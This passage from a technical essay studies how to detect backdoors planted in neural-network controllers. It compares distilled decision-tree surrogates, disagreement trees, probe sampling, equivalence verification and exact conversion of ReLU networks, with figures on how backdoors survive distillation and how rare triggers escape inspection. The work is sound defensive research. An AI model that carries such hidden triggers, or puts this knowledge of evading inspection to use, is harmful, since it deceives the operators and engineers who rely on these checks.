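Similarity between teacher and student may be a third factor. Chen and colleagues argue that a student learns more from a teacher built like itself, including more of the backdoor. With their cleansing step, the attack success rate for one of the two backdoors was 13.3% in students that differed from the teacher only in depth and 10.9% in those that differed only in width. It was 4.3% in students that differed in both and 3.3% in students with another design. The second backdoor showed no clear pattern (1.6%, 3.6%, 2.7% and 0.7%, in the same order). Without the cleansing step, the differences were also small and inconsistent. In another test, the first backdoor had a 10.5% success rate in a student with a different design from its teacher's, about the same as in the students that differed only in depth or width.

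Mansurov and colleagues' results also suggest that backdoors transfer better when the student resembles its teacher. In the setting where most of the backdoor transferred, students the same size as their teachers refused 69.0% and 85.5% of triggered requests, while smaller students refused 19.0% and 56.5%. But smaller students also have less capacity, so this comparison can't separate the effect of similarity from that of size. The persistent image backdoors also survived in students designed quite differently from their teachers, with attack success between 85% and 96%.

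So similarity between student and teacher can help a backdoor survive, but it isn't necessary. A decision tree is very unlike a neural network. It has no internal features to match and can't start from the network's weights, so a backdoor can reach it only through the recorded actions.

### Rare triggers and common triggers

These results suggest that what an inspector will see depends largely on how often the trigger appears in the recorded states. The surrogate usually loses the backdoor when the trigger is rare or absent, so its rules look clean. If the trigger is common, the surrogate copies the backdoor into rules the inspector can read, but those rules may look like part of the normal policy.

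Suppose the tank network had a different backdoor, which keeps the valve closed whenever the temperature is between 0.40 and 0.45. If the temperature is in that range 5% of the time when the level is above 0.5, about 4,000 of 80,000 recorded states above that level will have the valve closed. CART would easily find these states, and the tree would contain the rule "if level exceeds 0.5 and temperature is between 0.40 and 0.45, keep the valve closed". Nothing in the rule would show that someone planted it. An engineer might think that it protects equipment downstream, or that the network learned a harmless quirk in training.

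A common trigger has a disadvantage for the attacker, because the planted action also occurs in ordinary operation and can make the controller perform worse. Among the ImageNet teachers, a clean ResNet50 classified 76.7% of clean images correctly. The two persistent backdoors lowered this to 73.1% and 74.6%, while none of the four conventional ones lowered it by more than 1.1 points. An operator can notice such a drop only by knowing how well a clean network would do, and a buyer of a ready-made controller usually has no clean version to test.

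Recordings of ordinary operation are therefore enough to capture common triggers in the surrogate, and the difficult part is judging its rules. The surrogate will have no rule for a rare trigger unless the operator also queries the network in states that don't occur in ordinary operation.

### Evidence from control policies

No published experiment seems to have distilled a backdoored controller that takes continuous sensor readings into a tree or program and then checked whether the trigger appears in the rules. Work on backdoored controllers has focused on other defenses. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), for example, searches for the trigger directly by trying sequences of actions in continuous-control tasks.

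The closest result comes from research on copying policies without permission. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, worked with cart-pole, whose state has four readings, as many as the tank. Owners of a policy sometimes plant a watermark in it, a set of unusual responses they can later use to prove that a copy is theirs. Like a backdoor, a watermark appears only in response to particular inputs. This one consisted of fixed actions in a sequence of five states that never occur in the normal task.

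The researchers trained new networks to imitate how watermarked policies from three training algorithms behaved in the normal task. In that task, the copies earned the same reward as the originals. In the environment that tests for the watermark, the copies behaved quite differently from the originals and earned a different reward, so the planted responses had not carried over. In a separate test of the same copying method, a copy's action probabilities were very close to the original's in 97% of states. A copy can thus be accurate in ordinary operation but fail to reproduce planted behavior, even when the state has only four readings.

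This still falls short of the missing experiment, because the copies were neural networks and the triggering states were impossible in normal operation. The paper also shows the result in a graph without exact figures. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) raises the possibility that its watermark might not survive distillation either, as a side effect of imperfect copying.

*TMT* (2026) tested cleansing on simulated robot arms controlled by large networks that receive camera images and written instructions. The student started as an exact copy of the backdoored policy. It was shown each scene with and without the trigger and trained to act in both cases as the original does without the trigger. For three backdoors, the share of tasks completed with the trigger present rose from at most 0.4% to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and performance without the trigger changed by at most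 2.2 points. These preliminary results show that retraining can remove planted behavior from a control policy, but they don't show what an ordinary distilled copy would keep. The method also requires scenes that contain the trigger, which an inspector doesn't have.

The basic cause of the image results also applies to a tree that imitates a tank or vehicle controller, because it doesn't depend on images or on neural students. A student can't directly copy a response that never appears in its training data, and a tree has fewer indirect ways to pick one up. Pruning and limits on depth and leaf size can also remove a backdoor that did reach the training data. I therefore expect rare triggers to vanish from surrogates distilled from ordinary rollouts at least as reliably as they did on ImageNet.

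However, the number of inputs makes a large difference. A 224-by-224-pixel color image has 150,528 values, so random sampling will practically never produce a particular patch. The tank has only four readings, so uniform sampling can reach its trigger region. The near-zero figures for image students therefore provide little evidence about a surrogate distilled from uniform samples of the tank's readings.

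Controllers with continuous commands may also reveal more of a backdoor near its trigger. If the planted action fades toward the edge of the trigger region, as it seems to in *Stop-and-Go*, a recording that only came close to the trigger could contain a weak version of the action. It is unknown whether a tree would turn that into a readable rule.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run, because researchers already have backdoored controllers with known triggers. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), for example, describes one for a wheeled robot, with a narrow region of the state space as its trigger. Researchers could distill such a controller into two decision trees, one trained on ordinary rollouts and one on uniformly sampled states, then count how often each tree takes the planted action inside the trigger region.

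## Finding where the surrogate and the network disagree

A surrogate that does not reproduce the backdoor describes the network poorly, but it is a good reference. For example, the two-leaf tank tree disagrees with the backdoored network only in the trigger region, so an inspector can look for the backdoor where their outputs differ.

If the surrogate copied the backdoor, it chooses the same actions as the network in the trigger region, so comparing their actions won't reveal the backdoor. The planted action then appears in the surrogate's rules, so it makes sense to read those too. Comparing actions can reveal a backdoor that the surrogate missed, but only if at least one query falls inside the trigger region and the inspector can distinguish the resulting disagreement from ordinary copying errors.

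### Fitting a tree to the disagreements

A list of thousands of disagreeing states is hard to read, but a second decision tree can summarize it:

1. Choose the probe states.
2. Query the network and the surrogate in each state, and label the state "agree" or "differ".
3. Fit a tree to these labels.
4. For each leaf with the label "differ", combine the tests on its path into one range per reading.

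Each of these leaves describes a disagreement region, a set of states where the surrogate and the network choose clearly different actions. An ideal difference tree for the tank has one such leaf, and its ranges for level, inflow and temperature define the trigger.

Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, developed this procedure under the name DeltaXplainer. They wanted to show how a classifier changes when someone retrains it on newer data. In a loan-approval example, one of their rules covers applicants with a salary above about 170,825, an education level from 7.17 to 9.17 and an age of at most 109.62. (The researchers had shifted these values upward on purpose, which explains the ages.)

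The experiments compared two random forests, which are classifiers made of many trees that vote. The first was trained on the first part of a dataset, and the second on the whole dataset after the later part had been altered. The table gives averages over ten runs on the loan data, with no minimum leaf size. Precision is the share of flagged states in which the two forests differ, and recall is the share of differences that the rules flag.

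| Alteration | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to some features | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 14.5 |
| Feature values permuted | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 452.8 |
| Fixed amount added to some features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The fixed shift changed the forest's answers in one block of states, which a single rule described perfectly. The noise caused small, scattered differences, and the rules missed 88% of them. Their accuracy was still 0.99, but a tree with no rules would have scored about the same because the forests agreed almost everywhere. When each leaf had to hold at least 1% of the samples, the method found no rules for the noise.

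A backdoor is one compact block, like the shift, and small, like the noise. The shift's rule covered 6.4% of the data, about 500 times the tank's trigger region. DeltaXplainer also takes its probes from the two models' training data, on the assumption that the interesting differences lie there. It handles only binary classifiers.

Reweighting the probes partly solves the size problem. Of 100,000 uniform probes, about 12 land in the trigger region, and without reweighting, the first useful split would reduce impurity by only about 0.0000001. But the probes are now labeled by whether the surrogate and the network disagree, so the inspector can give the 12 disagreeing states the same total weight as all the others together. The split on temperature at 0.80 then reduces impurity by 0.33. This weighting was not possible when training the surrogate, because nothing yet distinguished the trigger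 states from other states with a closed valve.

Twelve trigger states locate the region only roughly, since the smallest box that contains them covers about 60% of the region's volume on average. A second round of probes takes little extra work. If the inspector samples a box around those states that is 0.1 wide in each of the three readings, one probe in eight hits the trigger region, so 10,000 probes yield about 1,250 trigger states.

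### Joint surrogate trees

A difference tree shows where two models differ but not what each does nearby. *What Changed?* (Nair, Mattetti and colleagues) compared models by building a set of readable rules for each. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) instead grew trees for both models together. The two trees share their tests from the root until a single further test would describe one of the models perfectly, and from there each model has its own branch. The joint tree predicts a difference wherever two overlapping leaves have different outputs.

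Across 26 pairs of models, joint trees, which share tests between the two models, produced an average of 21 rules, compared with 337 for two trees grown separately. Precision was about the same, but recall was 23% lower on average, and much lower for some pairs. In one pair, a neural network and a random forest disagreed on 11% of the test data. The separate trees found 32% of those disagreements with 725 rules, while the joint tree found 2% with nine rules.

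Joint trees help an engineer see a known change in context, but they are poor at finding a rare trigger because they replace the network with another small tree. In the tank, the two trees would separate immediately, since one test on level describes the reference perfectly. The network's branch would then have the same problems as the original surrogate. Haldar and colleagues allow six tests per path, and the complete backdoor branch needs seven. Their refinement step adds tests only to leaves that already contribute to a predicted difference, so it would not extend the unfinished branch.

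A difference tree avoids this problem because it learns from the network's actual outputs. In Haldar and colleagues' experiments, it was less accurate on average than the joint trees, but the gap was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Continuous commands

Two continuous commands are almost never identical, so the inspector needs a threshold τ and labels a state "differ" when

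|network's command − surrogate's command| > τ.

Haldar and colleagues suggest this kind of threshold for extending their method to numerical outputs. The right value depends on the size of the ordinary copying errors. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10% of the command's range, roughly the size of ORCAID's errors on the hopper. Of 100,000 probes, a threshold of 20% would flag about 4,550 ordinary states, 30% would flag 270, and 40% would flag six. Real errors tend to include more extreme values than normally distributed ones, so the actual counts would probably be higher.

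A high threshold can hide the backdoor. The car in the recorded *Stop-and-Go* crash was barely accelerating, so if the clean controller had braked gently there, the two controllers' outputs would have differed only slightly, even though the result was a collision. Running the difference tree at several thresholds helps, because a region where the disagreement tapers off at the edge grows steadily as the threshold τ falls, while new ordinary errors appear in many places at once.

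### Telling a backdoor from copying errors

The two-leaf tree was an ideal reference because it made no ordinary mistakes, but a more realistic surrogate makes many. Suppose the tank network's switching level falls from 0.56 to 0.44 as inflow rises from 0 to 1, while the surrogate always switches at 0.5. The surrogate then takes the wrong action in two thin wedges that together cover 3% of the state space, so its fidelity outside the trigger region is 97%.

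With 100,000 uniform probes, the counts are:

- **Copying errors:** 3% of 100,000, or about 3,000.
- **Trigger states:** 0.0125% of 100,000, or about 12.

Only 12 of about 3,012 disagreements, or 0.4%, come from the backdoor, and the rest are copying errors. More probes wouldn't raise that share, because both counts grow in proportion. Raising the surrogate's fidelity to 99.9% would increase the share to 11%, because only about 100 copying errors would remain. The surrogate used for this comparison can be much larger than a tree meant for reading, since only the difference tree has to be short.

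The inspector can also rank the disagreements by how suspicious they look. Four criteria are useful, and each can mislead.

The states where the surrogate's command differs most from the network's deserve attention first. If a valve can only be open or closed, every disagreement is the same size, but the difference between the network's scores for the two actions can be used instead. The scores are almost equal near a switching boundary, whereas a backdoored network may score the planted action much higher. But ordinary controllers sometimes jump between extreme commands, and a slightly misplaced threshold in the surrogate then produces the largest possible difference in commands.

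Disagreements can be filtered by their distance from a normal switching boundary. In the tank, every copying error occurs at a level between 0.44 and 0.56, so discarding that band removes all 3,000 errors and leaves only the 12 trigger states. The same filter would remove a trigger inside the band. It can also flag a harmless rule that the surrogate failed to learn, such as an emergency shutdown that operates far from the usual boundary.

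**Compactness.** The wedges extend across every temperature and pump power, and a box drawn around either one contains as many agreeing states as disagreeing ones. In the trigger box, every probe disagrees. Running fresh probes inside each candidate box gives an estimate of the share of states that disagree. But a tree's leaves are also boxes, so a leaf with the wrong action creates a compact block of ordinary errors. A backdoor that depends on only one reading occupies a wide slab, so it won't look compact.

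*I Don't Think So* (2021), a paper on comparing learned agents, runs one agent and, wherever a second agent would act differently, simulates what the second would do from there. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) similarly follows both policies for a fixed number of steps after each disagreement and records where they end up. If the simulator can start from the probe states, an inspector can run such paired simulations from them. Most disagreements in the wedges would have little effect, because the valve would open only slightly early or late.

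Cases where the surrogate does better than the network are the most suspicious, since a well-trained network should rarely perform worse than its rough copy. This test can understate a backdoor that acts briefly or takes a long time to cause damage. For example, a short simulation of the tank would show only slightly more liquid. The test can also exaggerate the importance of a copying error when the tank is close to overflowing.

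None of these criteria is reliable enough to justify deleting everything that ranks low. It is safer to inspect the top of each list separately than to combine the criteria into one score, because a trigger that looks ordinary by one criterion may stand out by another.

### Choosing the probes

Ranking is useless if no probe lands in the trigger region. Many distillation papers test fidelity on the same kind of data they train on, so their tests cover only ordinary behavior. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, fits trees to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and measures fidelity on 20,000 held-out pairs.

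Adding random noise to recorded states moves the probes outward from those states. Suppose, as before, that the tank's temperature never exceeds 0.70 when inflow is near 0.33. The table shows the chance that one probe hits the trigger region. The noise figures are for probes that start from a favorable recorded state, with a level of 0.62, an inflow of 0.33 and a temperature of 0.70.

| Probe | Chance of a hit |
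|---|---|
| Recorded state, no noise | 0 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.01 | practically 0 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.05 | 1 in 320 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.15 | 1 in 610 |
| Uniform over all readings | 1 in 8,000 |

When the trigger lies just outside ordinary operation, adding a suitable amount of noise to recorded states is far more efficient than uniform sampling. With too little noise, the probes never reach the trigger. Most recorded states are farther from the trigger than this one, so the average chance of reaching it is lower, and the inspector doesn't know in advance how much noise to add.

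Unlike random probes, a regular grid is guaranteed to hit every box above a certain size. With 20 evenly spaced values per reading, each in the middle of a band 0.05 wide, the tank needs 20⁴ = 160,000 probes, and at least one falls inside any box that is at least 0.05 wide in every reading. Exactly 20 fall inside the tank's own trigger, one for each value of pump power. The number of probes grows exponentially with the number of readings, so the same grid for the half-cheetah's 17 readings would need 20¹⁷ probes, or about 10²².

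Uniform random sampling scales better than this comparison might suggest, because its chance of hitting a trigger depends on how many readings the trigger involves, not on how many the network receives. If a half-cheetah trigger confined three of the 17 readings to 5% of their ranges each, a uniform probe would hit it with probability 1 in 8,000. There are 680 ways to choose three readings from 17, and the combined ranges of each set of three divide into 8,000 boxes of this size. With 150,000 random probes, the chance of hitting every box across all 680 sets at least once is about 96%.

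But many random combinations are physically impossible, such as a robot whose joints move at top speed in opposite directions while its body stays still. A surrogate trained only on rollouts has no data for these states and will often disagree with the network on them, which adds to the false alarms. Training the surrogate on uniform samples as well reduces these errors. For the reasons given earlier, the surrogate will usually not learn the network's behavior on the few trigger states among those samples, so it can still serve as a reference without the hidden behavior.

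Another approach is to search for the largest gap directly. The search starts from a probe, makes the small change in the readings that increases the gap most, and repeats. This works where the gap rises gradually toward a peak. In the tank, the gap is zero right up to the edge of the trigger region, so a search that starts outside has no direction to follow and never improves on its starting point. A backdoor with faded edges does give the search a direction, but only from nearby states. The search is therefore most useful after a broad sample, to explore around the disagreements the sample found.

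### Asking a solver instead of sampling

Agreement at any number of probes leaves open what happens between them. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) makes this point about testing in general, since each test covers one input. Formal verification covers a whole set. The inspector specifies a box of states and a tolerance ε, and a solver searches the box for a state where the two commands differ by more than ε. If it finds one, that state is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, then

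|network(s) − surrogate(s)| ≤ ε for every state s in the box.

*SimCert* (2026) uses this definition to compare a network with a compressed version of itself. For discrete actions, the corresponding property is that both policies choose the same action in every state.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) presents NNEquiv, a tool that sends a whole set of states through both networks. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Where a unit's input could have either sign, NNEquiv can split the set in two. Both networks are linear on each final piece, so finding the largest gap between their outputs is a routine optimization problem. To limit the number of pieces, NNEquiv first replaces some units with approximate bounds and splits only when those bounds are too loose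 to determine whether the networks are equivalent.

The number of pieces can still grow exponentially. The same paper proves that checking the tolerance property is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that checking for identical choices of action is also coNP-complete. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that even without a neural network, comparing a single decision tree with an ensemble of trees is NP-hard.

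In practice, the tools handle small controllers. The table includes VeryDiff, the tool from the 2024 paper. The collision-avoidance networks, which advise pilots, have five inputs and 250 ReLU units.

| Tool | Networks compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NNEquiv | Collision-avoidance networks and smaller students | Proofs in 85 and 109 seconds |
| NNEquiv | Collision-avoidance networks and retrained versions | Proofs in 167 and 327 seconds |
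| VeryDiff | Collision-avoidance networks and pruned versions | 150 proofs and 153 counterexamples in 306 queries |
| VeryDiff | Digit classifier with 784 inputs and 200 ReLU units, and a pruned version | 352 proofs and 62 counterexamples in 701 queries |

Every collision-avoidance comparison used a tolerance of 0.05, and VeryDiff had two minutes per query. An older tool based on mixed-integer programming reached its three-hour limit on three of NNEquiv's four comparisons. VeryDiff also worked on digit classifiers with up to 3,072 ReLU units, but only for small changes to a given image. The collision-avoidance queries also covered only parts of the state space, so checking all of it would take longer. Still, a network for the tank, with four readings and a few hundred units, should be small enough to check.

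VeryDiff gets much of its speed from tracking the difference between two networks layer by layer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the advantage with two identical networks. Bounds on each network get looser at every layer, so subtracting them at the end leaves an apparent gap, while bounds on the difference stay at exactly zero. This approach works best when the networks have similar weights. An earlier tool of this type was fast when the average weight differed by 0.00009 but timed out at strict tolerances when it differed by 0.48.

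A decision tree has no weights to match with the network's, so it gains nothing from this technique. It offers another simplification, because each leaf covers a known region with one action. The inspector can check the leaves one at a time with a standard verifier for single networks. The two-leaf tank tree requires two queries:

- Does the network ever open the valve when the level is at most 0.5?
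- Does it ever close the valve when the level is above 0.5?

A leaf with a linear formula needs only a small addition that subtracts the formula from the network's output. But the number of queries grows with the size of the tree. A tree with 1,801 leaves, the size of the smaller trees in the multi-agent paper, would take about 50 hours at 100 seconds per leaf.

The first counterexamples will probably be ordinary copying errors, since the wedges are 240 times larger than the trigger region. The inspector can deal with them by retraining the surrogate in a loop:

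1. Ask the solver for a state where the gap exceeds ε.
2. Query the network in many states around the counterexample.
3. Add these states, with the network's actions, to the training data and refit the surrogate.
4. Repeat until the solver finds a proof or runs out of time.

Step 2 matters because a single new state would produce only a very narrow rule. Suppose the solver returns the state with level 0.62, inflow 0.33 and temperature 0.82. A box that extends 0.05 in each direction from these readings contains the whole trigger region, and 1,000 probes inside it include about 125 trigger states. With these states in the training data and enough tree depth, CART can produce a surrogate whose rules include the backdoor. The earlier surrogate is worth keeping as the clean reference.

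The 2021 paper suggests using counterexamples for retraining and reports that NNEquiv found a counterexample in 890 of 900 test boxes, in 2.7 seconds on average. But the researchers had created each box by sampling random states until the networks differed, then centering the box on that state. The result shows that the tool is quick near a known difference, but is weaker evidence that it can find an isolated one in a large box. General verifiers that also run an optimization search can be better at finding counterexamples. On the digit classifiers, one of them found 110, compared with 62 for VeryDiff.

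Requiring identical actions right up to a switching boundary can keep the loop running indefinitely, because the surrogate's boundary is never exactly right. VeryDiff offers a weaker property that requires agreement only where the first network's confidence in its choice exceeds a set value. Teuber and colleagues introduced it because pruning always changes a network's behavior somewhere, so complete agreement over large areas is unrealistic. They assume the first network is trustworthy, but here it is the one under inspection, and the check would miss a planted action that it takes with low confidence. Excluding a narrow band around the known boundary is safer, if the inspector samples that band separately.

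A proof for the whole range of readings would rule out any trigger region, however small, in which the gap exceeds ε. If the surrogate needs thousands of leaves to stay within ε of the network, converting the network exactly may be simpler. The proof also applies only to the network as a mathematical function, whereas the controller in the plant computes with rounded numbers. Teuber and colleagues note that the available tools for comparing networks give no principled guarantee against rounding errors.

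## Converting the network exactly into a tree or linear regions

The surrogates described so far learn from the network's outputs in a finite set of states, so they can miss its behavior in other states. An operator who has the weights of a ReLU network can avoid this by converting the network exactly into a tree, which chooses the same action as the network in every state. The weights determine a finite number of linear laws and the exact set of states where each applies, and a program can compute these without running the controller. The conversion takes less than a minute for a small controller, but the number of laws can grow so quickly with the number of inputs that larger networks are impractical to convert.

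### Why a ReLU network is piecewise linear

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A state's activation pattern is the list of units that are on, meaning their output is positive. While the pattern stays the same, the network only takes weighted sums of weighted sums, which are still weighted sums, so the command is a single linear formula in the readings. The states that share this formula form a linear region with flat sides.

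Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka (2020), in *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC*, show how to compute the formula for any state s. Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, and constants b₁, b₂ and b₃. Let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on in state s and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then

command = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁·s + W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

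The first term holds the weights on the readings, and the rest is a constant. Both stay the same until some unit switches.

Orfanos and Lelis (2023) work through a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*. The table shows what the network computes in the state x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = −0.5.

| Hidden unit | Weighted sum | Value in this state | On or off | Weight in the output |
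|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4 | −1.35 | off | −2.0 |
| 2 | 0.2x₁ + 2.0x₂ + 0.6 | −0.30 | off | −2.4 |
| 3 | 1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2 | 1.75 | on | 1.2 |

The output adds a constant of 1.4. Since only the third unit is on, the law is 1.2 × (1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2) + 1.4, which simplifies to 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84. In this state it gives 3.5, the same as the network.

If x₁ stays at 0.5 while x₂ rises from −0.5 to 0, the second unit turns on at x₂ = −0.35 and the law becomes 0.72x₁ − 4.92x₂ + 1.40. Both laws give 3.482 at the boundary, so the output doesn't jump. Beyond the boundary, it falls 41 times as steeply and reaches 1.76 at x₂ = 0. A continuous command from a ReLU network never jumps, so a planted command must have a ramp around its trigger region, though the ramp can be very narrow.

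Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to count the regions that a policy passes through. They draw a straight line between each pair of successive states and mark positions along it with a number u from 0 to 1. They find any value of u at which a first-layer unit switches and cut the line there, then repeat this on each piece for the second layer, and so on. In the example above there is one cut, at u = 0.3. The line may cross regions that the controller never encounters, because it acts only at the two ends.

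A first-layer unit switches on or off along a flat boundary that runs through the whole state space. A deeper unit's boundary bends wherever it crosses one from an earlier layer, because the unit's inputs are a different linear function of the state on the other side. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, note that such a boundary can cross itself or consist of separate pieces. This makes it hard to picture the regions from the weights alone, even in a network with two inputs.

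Control engineers already use piecewise-linear laws in explicit model predictive control, where they solve an optimization problem in advance and store the answer as a table of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear law. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka point out that a ReLU policy has the same mathematical form. In both cases, the number of regions can grow exponentially.

### The conversion step by step

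The method of Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, applies to policies that choose from a fixed set of actions. The network computes a score for each action and takes the action with the highest score. The conversion works as follows:

1. Start with a single node that covers the whole state space.
2. Express the weighted sum of each unit as a linear formula in the readings, as far as the splits made so far allow.
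3. If some unit can be both on and off within the node's states, split the node along the boundary where that unit's sum is zero. Take units from the earliest layer first, because the formulas for later layers depend on them.
4. If no unit can switch any more but two actions can each have the highest score, split the node where their scores are equal.
5. If one action always has the highest score, turn the node into a leaf with that action.
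6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on every new node until only leaves remain.

The checks in steps 3 and 4 are linear programs that test whether any state satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Standard software solves them quickly. The algorithm doesn't create a branch if no state satisfies its inequalities, which makes the tree much smaller. Without these checks, splitting every node on every unit would produce 2¹²⁸ branches, or about 3 × 10³⁸, for a network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

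The result is an ordinary oblique tree with sharp boundaries, because the branch taken at each test depends only on whether a weighted sum is positive. Chang and colleagues call it a soft decision tree because each test passes that sum through a smooth function.

Their worked example has two readings, x₀ and x₁, one hidden unit and three actions. The hidden unit's weighted sum is simply x₁. Action 1 always scores 0.001, action 2 always scores 0, and the score of action 3 is the hidden unit's output. The conversion needs two splits:

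- **Root:** the hidden unit can be on or off, so the first split is at x₁ = 0.
- **x₁ ≤ 0:** the unit is off and the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0. Action 1 always wins, so this node is a leaf.
- **x₁ > 0:** the scores are 0.001, 0 and x₁. Actions 1 and 3 can both win, so the second split is at x₁ = 0.001.
- **The last two leaves:** the network takes action 1 up to 0.001 and action 3 above it.

The hidden unit switches at 0, but the controller changes its action at 0.001. A tree fitted to samples could easily get this threshold wrong. If the operator draws 1,000 values of x₁ uniformly between −1 and 1, there is a 61% chance that none falls between 0 and 0.001, and the operator then can't tell from the data whether the action changes at 0 or at 0.001. The exact tree also has no leaf for action 2, which proves that the network never takes that action, whereas sampling could only make this seem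 likely.

### What the theorem guarantees

Chang and colleagues prove that the tree and the network choose the same action in every possible state. They go through the network layer by layer and show that, within each leaf, the tree's formulas equal the values the network computes. The tree's fidelity is therefore 100% under any probe distribution.

For the backdoored tank, the exact tree must therefore have one or more leaves that together fill the trigger region and close the valve at levels above 0.5. This holds even though the region occupies one part in 8,000 of the space and the tank never enters it in ordinary operation. The conversion has no impurity threshold or minimum leaf size that could stop it early.

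The guarantee holds only if the operator has the weights and the hidden units are piecewise linear. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to convolutional and recurrent networks and to other piecewise-linear units. Smooth units, such as the tanh units in many controllers, have to be approximated by straight pieces. The conversion is then no longer exact, and the approximation can add so many regions that conversion becomes infeasible.

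The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. Linear programming solvers typically tolerate errors of around one part in a million, so they could wrongly discard a region thinner than that. A trigger that thin would be of little use to an attacker, because ordinary sensor noise would move the readings out of it. Scaling mistakes are more common. Many policies normalize their sensor readings before the network receives them, so anyone interpreting the tree has to convert its thresholds back into physical units.

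### How large the exact tree can get

Suppose the network has d readings and n units in each of h hidden layers. Chang and colleagues' bound on the number of nodes in the tree is proportional to

(nᵈ / d!)ʰ × 2ᵃ,

where a is the number of actions. The first factor comes from geometry. In d dimensions, n flat cuts produce at most about nᵈ/d! pieces when n is much larger than d, and each further layer can cut every existing piece into that many again. The table gives this factor for two hidden layers of 64 units.

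| Readings | Main factor of the bound |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 4 million |
| 4 (the tank) | about 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | about 10²³ |
| 17 (the half-cheetah) | about 2 × 10³² |

These are upper bounds, and real trees can be far smaller. Chang and colleagues describe the growth as polynomial in the network's width, which is true if the numbers of readings and layers stay fixed. But the number of readings is in the exponent, so doubling the width of both layers multiplies the factor by 16 with two readings and by about a million with ten.

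Earlier theory by Hanin and Rolnick, which Cohan and colleagues cite, gives a more typical figure. In an untrained network, the average number of linear regions is at most roughly the number of units raised to the power of the number of readings. For 128 units, this bound is about 16,000 regions with two readings, 270 million with four and 10²¹ with ten. Gaines and Bi describe the exact calculation as intractable for most networks, and *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that even counting the regions is computationally hard.

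Faster software raises the limit only slightly. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists regions by stepping across the sides of one region into its neighbors, processes separate parts of the network's geometry in parallel, and is more than 150 times faster than competing tools. The paper applies this method to networks that help prove a system's stability, not to policies, but the geometry is the same. That speedup could cut a week of computing to about an hour, which might be enough for a controller like the tank's, but it would make no practical difference for a network with 10²¹ regions.

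An operator can reduce the work without losing anything relevant by starting from the range of readings the sensors can report instead of the whole input space. For the tank, the root node would be the box in which all four readings lie between 0 and 1.

### Experiments on small controllers

Chang and colleagues tested the conversion on two standard tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the policy receives two readings and chooses among three actions. CartPole, the pole-balancing task, has four readings and two actions. The networks were small; the largest described for MountainCar had two hidden layers of 32 units, and those described for CartPole had one or two layers of eight.

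Every conversion took less than 60 seconds. The trees for CartPole grew faster with network size than those for MountainCar, which the researchers attribute to CartPole's extra readings. Discarding empty branches shrank the tree by a larger percentage when the network had more layers.

They then used the trees to speed up formal verification. For MountainCar, the solver had to prove that the car reaches the top of the hill in time from every starting point in a narrow interval. For CartPole, it had to prove that the pole is still nearly upright at the end of the run. Replacing the network with its exact tree made the proof up to 21 times faster for MountainCar and up to twice as fast for CartPole.

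Those figures come from a method that computes the reachable states a step or two at a time. The solver did much worse when given the whole run at once. Within 60,000 seconds, it handled 38 steps with the one-unit network and 64 with the equivalent three-leaf tree. For CartPole, it handled at most ten steps with any controller.

Because the tree and the network act identically, a proof about the tree also applies to the network, which isn't true of a proof about a distilled program. But these proofs cover only runs that begin in the stated starting states, so the car's network could still have a backdoor in states that those runs never reach. To rule that out, an inspector has to examine the tree's leaves or prove a property of the whole state space.

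### How many regions trained policies use

The bounds describe what a network of a given size could do, whereas Cohan and colleagues measured what trained policies do on four simulated locomotion tasks, including the half-cheetah and the swimmer. They trained 18 network designs with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers, and repeated each experiment five times.

The number of region boundaries crossed on the final policy's path rose by only about 50% between the start and end of training. The researchers had expected training to add many regions along the paths that a policy takes, because smaller regions allow finer control. The number of crossings was roughly proportional to the number of units and depended only slightly on depth. Random straight lines through the origin of the state space had about one crossing per unit, and training hardly changed that.

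Paths produced by random actions crossed about as many boundaries per unit length as the final policy's path did. This suggests that a network divides the parts of the state space that its policy rarely visits about as finely as the parts it normally visits. If so, an inspector who converted only the normally visited parts would leave many control laws unread, and any of them could contain a planted action.

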